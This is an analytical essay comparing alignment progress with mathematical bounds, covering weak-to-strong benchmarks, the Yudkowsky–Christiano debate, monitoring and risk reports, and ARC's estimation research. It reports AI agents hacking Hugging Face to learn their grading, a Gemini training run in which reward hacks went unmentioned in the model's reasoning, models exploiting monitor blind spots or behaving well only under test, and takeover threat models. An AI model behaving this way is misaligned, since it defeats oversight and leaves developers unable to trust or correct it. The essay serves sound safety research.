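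The agents' results look mostly like optimisation too. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods in the August study trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model to favour one response over another. The April methods were more varied, and some succeeded in directions where the researchers had expected failure. But one that scored 0.93 started from an existing way of finding a model's beliefs in its internal activity, and added reweighted data, a search over small changes to the model, and an average over 16 runs.

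Chen and colleagues also tested whether more originality would help. They had two agents submit only ideas that an AI judge rated novel enough. The winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas, and did at least as well on the benchmarks as methods found without this rule. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

The rise from 0.23 to 0.97 in five days therefore resembles what happened in the week after Gilmer's theorem, when several groups raised the constant for union-closed sets from 0.01 to 0.382. In both cases the starting value was low partly because nobody had yet tried hard to raise it, but Gilmer's successors knew exactly how far their method could raise the constant.

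### Is there a method limit?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the student's error for two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. When the teacher has few neurons and the student has many, the student's error can't fall below the order of the square of the teacher's error.

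Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, give a short version of the argument, using formulas that approximate the errors of large networks. Measure error on a scale where a model that always answers zero has error 1. Split the function to be learned into separate components with weights $c_j$ that add up to 1. A small teacher can't represent everything, so on average it misses some fraction $r_j$ of component $j$, and its total error works out at $L_T=\sum c_jr_j$. Part of this error is random, because it depends on the teacher's particular neurons. The student can suppress that part by stopping its training early. But it can't restore what is consistently missing from the labels, so its own error $L_S$ satisfies

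$$L_S\;\ge\;\sum c_jr_j^2\;\ge\;\Bigl(\sum c_jr_j\Bigr)^2=L_T^2,$$

because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

In this model a student with correct labels would have no error at all, so if we compute PGR from errors, it is at most

$$\frac{L_T-L_T^2}{L_T}=1-L_T.$$

A teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a PGR of at most 0.9, and a teacher with an error of 0.9, barely better than useless, can produce at most 0.1. Medvedev and colleagues also consider PGR too coarse. If the teacher's error is 0.01, for example, students with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0001 score 0.95 and 0.99, although the first student's error is five times the second's.

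Oliveira and Paquette show that a student can reach this limit, up to a constant factor, when the function has a single component of a suitable type. This result assumes that their formulas describe the real networks accurately, as simulations suggest. With several components, the student may fall short because the components can require different stopping times. A student that never stops training ends up copying the teacher, which gives a PGR of 0.

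The limit doesn't apply to the Anthropic experiments, because the student in the theory learns about the task only from the teacher's labels, whereas a language model has already been trained on a large amount of text. Wen and colleagues' method, which scored 0.78, uses information already in the strong model. As with the laser method for matrix multiplication, researchers can get past the limit by using something it doesn't cover. No comparable limit seems to be known for pretrained language models, so there is no equivalent of 0.382 against which to judge the 0.97.

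### What can other people reuse?

The experimental set-up is probably the most reusable result so far. OpenAI's pairing of a weak teacher with a strong student gave theorists a phenomenon to explain, and Oliveira and Paquette list more than a dozen papers that try. Some relate the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with the teacher, and others to what the student can represent and the teacher can't. Anthropic reused the set-up in April, and both teams released their code so that others can run similar searches.

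The evidence that the methods themselves can be reused is mixed. The August methods worked on other benchmarks and larger models. The best April method worked on two new tasks, but the only method tested in production gave no clear gain there. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on. Maynard's sieve, by contrast, became a tool for problems unrelated to the bound of 600.

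### What a perfect score would leave open

A PGR of 1 means only that the student matches a model trained on correct labels. In the example with 60, 72 and 80, that model still gets a fifth of the questions wrong.

Researchers also can't compute PGR in the situation it is supposed to represent. If people can't judge the answers, they have no correct labels for training the model that sets the target or for testing the student. They would have to trust that a method with a high PGR on questions they can check also works on those they can't.

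Burns and colleagues give two reasons why present scores may be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may easily copy a human supervisor's mistakes. Today's strong models seem to have trouble copying a small model's mistakes, and larger students copied them less than smaller ones did. Second, the strong models had been trained on plenty of human text about tasks like those in the tests, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. The team wrote that aligning superhuman models will require more trust than good benchmark results alone can provide.

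This makes PGR more like the share of zeta zeros known to lie on the critical line than like the bound on prime gaps. Even a share of 100% would not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The endpoint in the August study is closer to what people want, since a model that never deceived anyone would be an achievement. But a perfect score on a benchmark doesn't establish that a model never deceives. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average, and a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 200 independent tests about 13% of the time. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that some failures have no benchmark yet, and that others may appear only when a model works on a task for days. A good score is therefore similar to a finite check of a conjecture.

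Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks can measure them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses the alignment work that benchmarks can't measure. It argues that much of this work is hard to define and hard for people to supervise, so automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned a system. This could happen even if no AI system were trying to sabotage the work.

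### Researchers who have made the comparison

*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022) draws on mathematics to defend partial progress in alignment. Shimi wouldn't bet on any alignment proposal of the time but thought the field was advancing anyway. Shimi's example is Yutaka Taniyama, whose friend Goro Shimura admired his gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Taniyama and Shimura formulated the conjecture about elliptic curves that led to Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimi also argues that complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, has gained more from asking why its problems are hard to solve than from waiting for clean answers.

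The comparison supports giving credit to incomplete ideas, but not scoring them. Taniyama's idea would have scored zero as progress toward Fermat's Last Theorem until Frey and Ribet connected elliptic curves to Fermat's equation in the 1980s.

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025) proposes measuring alignment auditing tools by how much they help AI agents find problems that researchers have deliberately planted in models. Marks thinks that without such a measure it is hard to tell which lines of research are working, or to explain to newcomers what they should work on. Richard Ngo replied in a comment that the greatest scientific advances introduce new concepts, and that nobody can specify in advance which problems these will solve. Both think a bad metric is worse than none, but Marks thinks this one could be good.

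Fabien Roger, another commenter, expects an auditing method to score close to either 0% or 100% on any given model, so raising a score from 50% to 60% would matter less than finding a method that clearly works where the others fail. Roger suspects that success might consist of one trick for one part of the problem and another for the next. The early proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem followed that pattern, with each proof covering one exponent. Marks gives intermediate scores more weight than Roger does, but isn't sure how much the disagreement matters.

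## Is alignment all-or-nothing in the way a conjecture is?

The union-closed sets conjecture is that some element always lies in at least half of the sets, so a proof for 49.9% would leave it open. Some alignment researchers think partial success with AI could likewise be worth little, because people may not get a chance to correct a mistake with the first system powerful enough to take control. Others think every reduction in failures makes a catastrophe less likely, or at least lets people use AI more safely for further research.

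### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, argued for the first view in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary science could align it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he argues that once a system is capable enough to kill everyone, a serious failure would leave no one to try again, so people have to succeed on the "first critical try".

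Yudkowsky illustrates the value of retries with an example from neural networks. For decades researchers built them with a function called the sigmoid, until they found that a much simpler one, the ReLU, works better. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Yudkowsky expects people to face the first dangerous system with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

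Researchers also can't practise on dangerous systems, so they have to develop their methods on weaker ones and hope the methods still work under very different conditions. Yudkowsky thinks some of the worst problems won't appear until systems are dangerous. For example, a system might behave well only because it is still too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. If capabilities also rise quickly, several safety measures could fail at once.

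None of this assumes that alignment has to be perfect. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* counts a system as aligned if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky even wrote that he would accept a useful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the methods people are developing won't reach even this very undemanding endpoint, so his claim is closer to a barrier result in mathematics.

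### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop a way to train AI models from human feedback, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that people may not agree on the danger until it is serious. He also accepts that there is a first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky treats this as if it meant that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano expects them to learn a lot by experimenting on small versions of the problem. He thinks the main difficulty is that nothing forces developers to solve alignment before they build AGI.

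Christiano also expects AI systems to be useful well before they could overpower humanity. They could speed up alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of the danger, so no single action would have to save the world.

On this view, progress adds up in small amounts. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk at about 10% and guessed that a much better understanding of the problem might cut it to 5%. One more researcher who contributed a thousandth of that change would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 20,000, which Christiano called a good deal.

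How much partly aligned systems can help depends on whether there is a stage at which AI can do useful research but can't yet overpower people. A comment published with *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that the two sides differ mostly over how hard it would be to stop at that stage. If capabilities jump past it, partly aligned systems will have little time to help.

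Both sides found support in the incidents of summer 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe the best-known one, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, complain that OpenAI only half admitted this at the end of July, and that the incident turned out to be much worse than its first announcements had implied.

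People did learn from these failures, though. As Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. This is the kind of trial and error that Christiano expected. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the agents were still too weak for a failure to be irreversible.

### What would have to be true for a threshold to exist?

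Progress in alignment can be partial even when the outcome is all-or-nothing. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, but halving its probability is still very valuable. Partial success would count for little only if the probability stayed high until the methods were nearly perfect.

One way this can happen is through repeated chances to fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For reversible threats, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the report's argument that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm. Some of these attempts would probably happen where Anthropic is monitoring, and Anthropic could fix the problem after catching one.

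Suppose a model makes ten attempts to cause damage while a monitor tries to catch them. If the damage is reversible, catching one attempt may be enough. The monitor has to catch all ten if even one success would be irreversible.

| Chance of catching each attempt | Chance of catching at least one | Chance of catching all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
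| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

For reversible harm, even the poor monitor in the first row does well. For irreversible harm, raising the monitor's success rate from 30% to 60% barely changes its chance of stopping every attempt, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 55 percentage points. With a thousand attempts, the monitor would need a 99.99% success rate to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. With one attempt there is no threshold, because the chance of stopping it is the monitor's success rate.

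Real attempts wouldn't be independent. A model that found a blind spot in the monitor could use it every time, and then ten attempts would give the monitor hardly a better chance of catching the model than one would.

There would also be a threshold if methods that work on weaker models stopped working at some level of capability. Better results below that level would then be weak evidence of what happens above it. Anthropic's report includes this possibility in its limitations, where it discusses capabilities and tendencies that "might change suddenly with scale". But it argues that Anthropic's newest models are probably similar to earlier ones, because Anthropic trained them in similar ways. Nobody has shown whether such a sudden change will happen.

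Christiano's view also assumes that failures in today's models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for people to learn from them, and that developers will act on what they learn. The first assumption seems likely to hold for at least some failures, such as agents that break into other systems to improve their scores. The second depends on companies that are competing with each other. Partial progress probably helps a lot with failures that people can notice and undo, and much less with other failures.

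### Proved bounds and measured scores

A proved bound is permanent and covers every case, while a measured score is one model's average over a chosen set of tests. The next model can do worse, and so can the same model on other tests.

Anthropic's own ratings show this. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. Because of that gap, an earlier rating for some chemical and biological risks now looks too favourable.

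A score also can't cover a behaviour nobody has thought to test for. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

The biggest difference is that models can change in response to the measurement. Counting primes doesn't change them, but developers often train a model on what they measure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case where this went wrong by accident. Google was penalising a model for reward hacking, or gaming its grading, and in one training run the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

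In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, which closed 61% of the gap if the target is zero. But signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

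A rough calculation shows that the first figure was misleading. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. On that assumption, unmentioned hacks rose from 112 to about 459, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801, a drop of 10%, even though the vocabulary had largely disappeared.

In a comparable run where the grading no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

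Cotra thinks the same problem may affect published alignment benchmarks, since it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game them. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

This difficulty resembles Selberg's example, in which a sieve cannot distinguish two sets although only one contains primes. A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when it might be under test can get the same score on every test of behaviour. Raising the score from 99% to 100% doesn't help tell them apart. The barrier is weaker here than for primes, because a real model may fail to recognise some tests, and then people can catch it. However, Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

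### Low risk from limited capabilities

A model can also pose little risk for reasons unrelated to alignment. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited ability to cause a catastrophe, rather than the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

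They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report.

A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed that the risk was low, citing the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. That reason weakens as models become more capable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section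 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR still considered the catastrophic risk from them low.

The models' limited capabilities also support much of the rest of Anthropic's argument. Its central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If so, the absence of serious misbehaviour in tests and monitoring is good evidence that the models aren't seriously misaligned.

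To see how much depends on this claim, suppose we start out thinking a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, and then see a clean record. If oversight would expose a misaligned model 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If it would expose one only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 8%. As models get better at avoiding detection, a clean record becomes weaker evidence of alignment.

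A theorem about primes doesn't lose its force in this way. The closest mathematical comparison is probably the checks of Mertens's conjecture, which we would expect to succeed whether or not the conjecture was true.

### Can alignment have real bounds?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is trying to estimate how a neural network behaves from its structure instead of from test runs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) sets out the problem. Let $M$ be a network and let $C$ be a second network that outputs 1 if $M$ has done something catastrophic and 0 otherwise. If inputs $x$ come from a distribution $D$, the probability of catastrophe is

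$$p=\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\bigl[C(M(x))\bigr].$$

The usual way to estimate $p$ is to try many random inputs and count the catastrophes. If $p$ is one in a billion, it takes about a billion inputs to see one catastrophe, and about 100 billion to estimate $p$ to within 10%.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) connects this to training. A developer could search for distributions of inputs that make a catastrophe likely while training $M$ to make it unlikely. This works poorly if catastrophes are so rare that none appears in the sample. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that any computation on random inputs has a "mechanistic" estimator, based on the computation's structure, that does at least as well as sampling.

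A single artificial neuron shows how one can do without samples. It adds up its inputs with certain weights to get a number $z$, and the ReLU then outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, $z$ also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The neuron's average output is therefore exactly

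$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.399\,\sigma.$$

Averaging over 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 1.5%.

In later layers the inputs are not independent and their distribution is not bell-shaped, so the calculation is no longer exact. ARC's method instead summarizes their distribution with numbers called cumulants, which include the averages and variances, and carries this summary from layer to layer. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many inputs. This brings the distribution of the sum closer to a bell curve, so a few cumulants describe it well.

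*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proves that its method is more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights, and confirms this in experiments. In June ARC opened a contest to improve the method, with prizes of at least \$100,000. The first round uses networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 590,000 weights (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

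These networks are untrained, so in the terms used for conjectures, this is a result for a restricted family that doesn't include any network people use. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares it to part of the first step in a proof by induction. The next step would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the network, which he expects to be much harder. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, extended the approach to several other random problems, again without learned parameters.

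Understanding what a network has learned is hard even when the network is tiny. According to Hilton's *AlgZoo* (2026), the largest trained model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that it seriously studied has 432, and ARC does not fully understand it. By comparison, the student model in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments had 4 billion parameters.

On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* on a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. Roughly, the idea is to add up an estimator's average squared error after one unit of computing, after two units, and so on. For sampling, the error after $N$ units is proportional to $1/N$, and the sum

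$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\cdots$$

grows without limit. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total.

ARC found such estimators for several problems, including the share of solutions to a random logic puzzle. But an internal OpenAI model, working with ARC, found a counterexample to the general statement. ARC's earlier estimators still work, and the original matching sampling principle is still open.

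*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the process ARC hopes for. Researchers would detect structure as it forms in a model during training and turn it into advice for an estimator. They would use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, then train the model to lower that probability. They could do this even if no test had produced such a failure. The process would also give them information that behavioural tests don't provide, which is what they need by analogy with Selberg's example.

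Even then, the estimate would apply only to the chosen distribution of inputs, and people may use the model on others. It would also count only the catastrophes that $C$ detects. Matching the accuracy of sampling may not be enough for very rare failures. If $p$ is one in a billion and the estimator is only as accurate as a million samples, its typical error is about 30 times $p$. A logarithmic speedup would reduce this error only slightly.

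The last step in Winer's process carries the same risk as Google's training run, because training a model to lower an estimate could make the estimate wrong instead of making the model safer. A theorem could rule this out by showing that the estimate stays accurate for every model that training might produce, but high accuracy on existing models wouldn't. So far, ARC has proved results only for much simpler cases.
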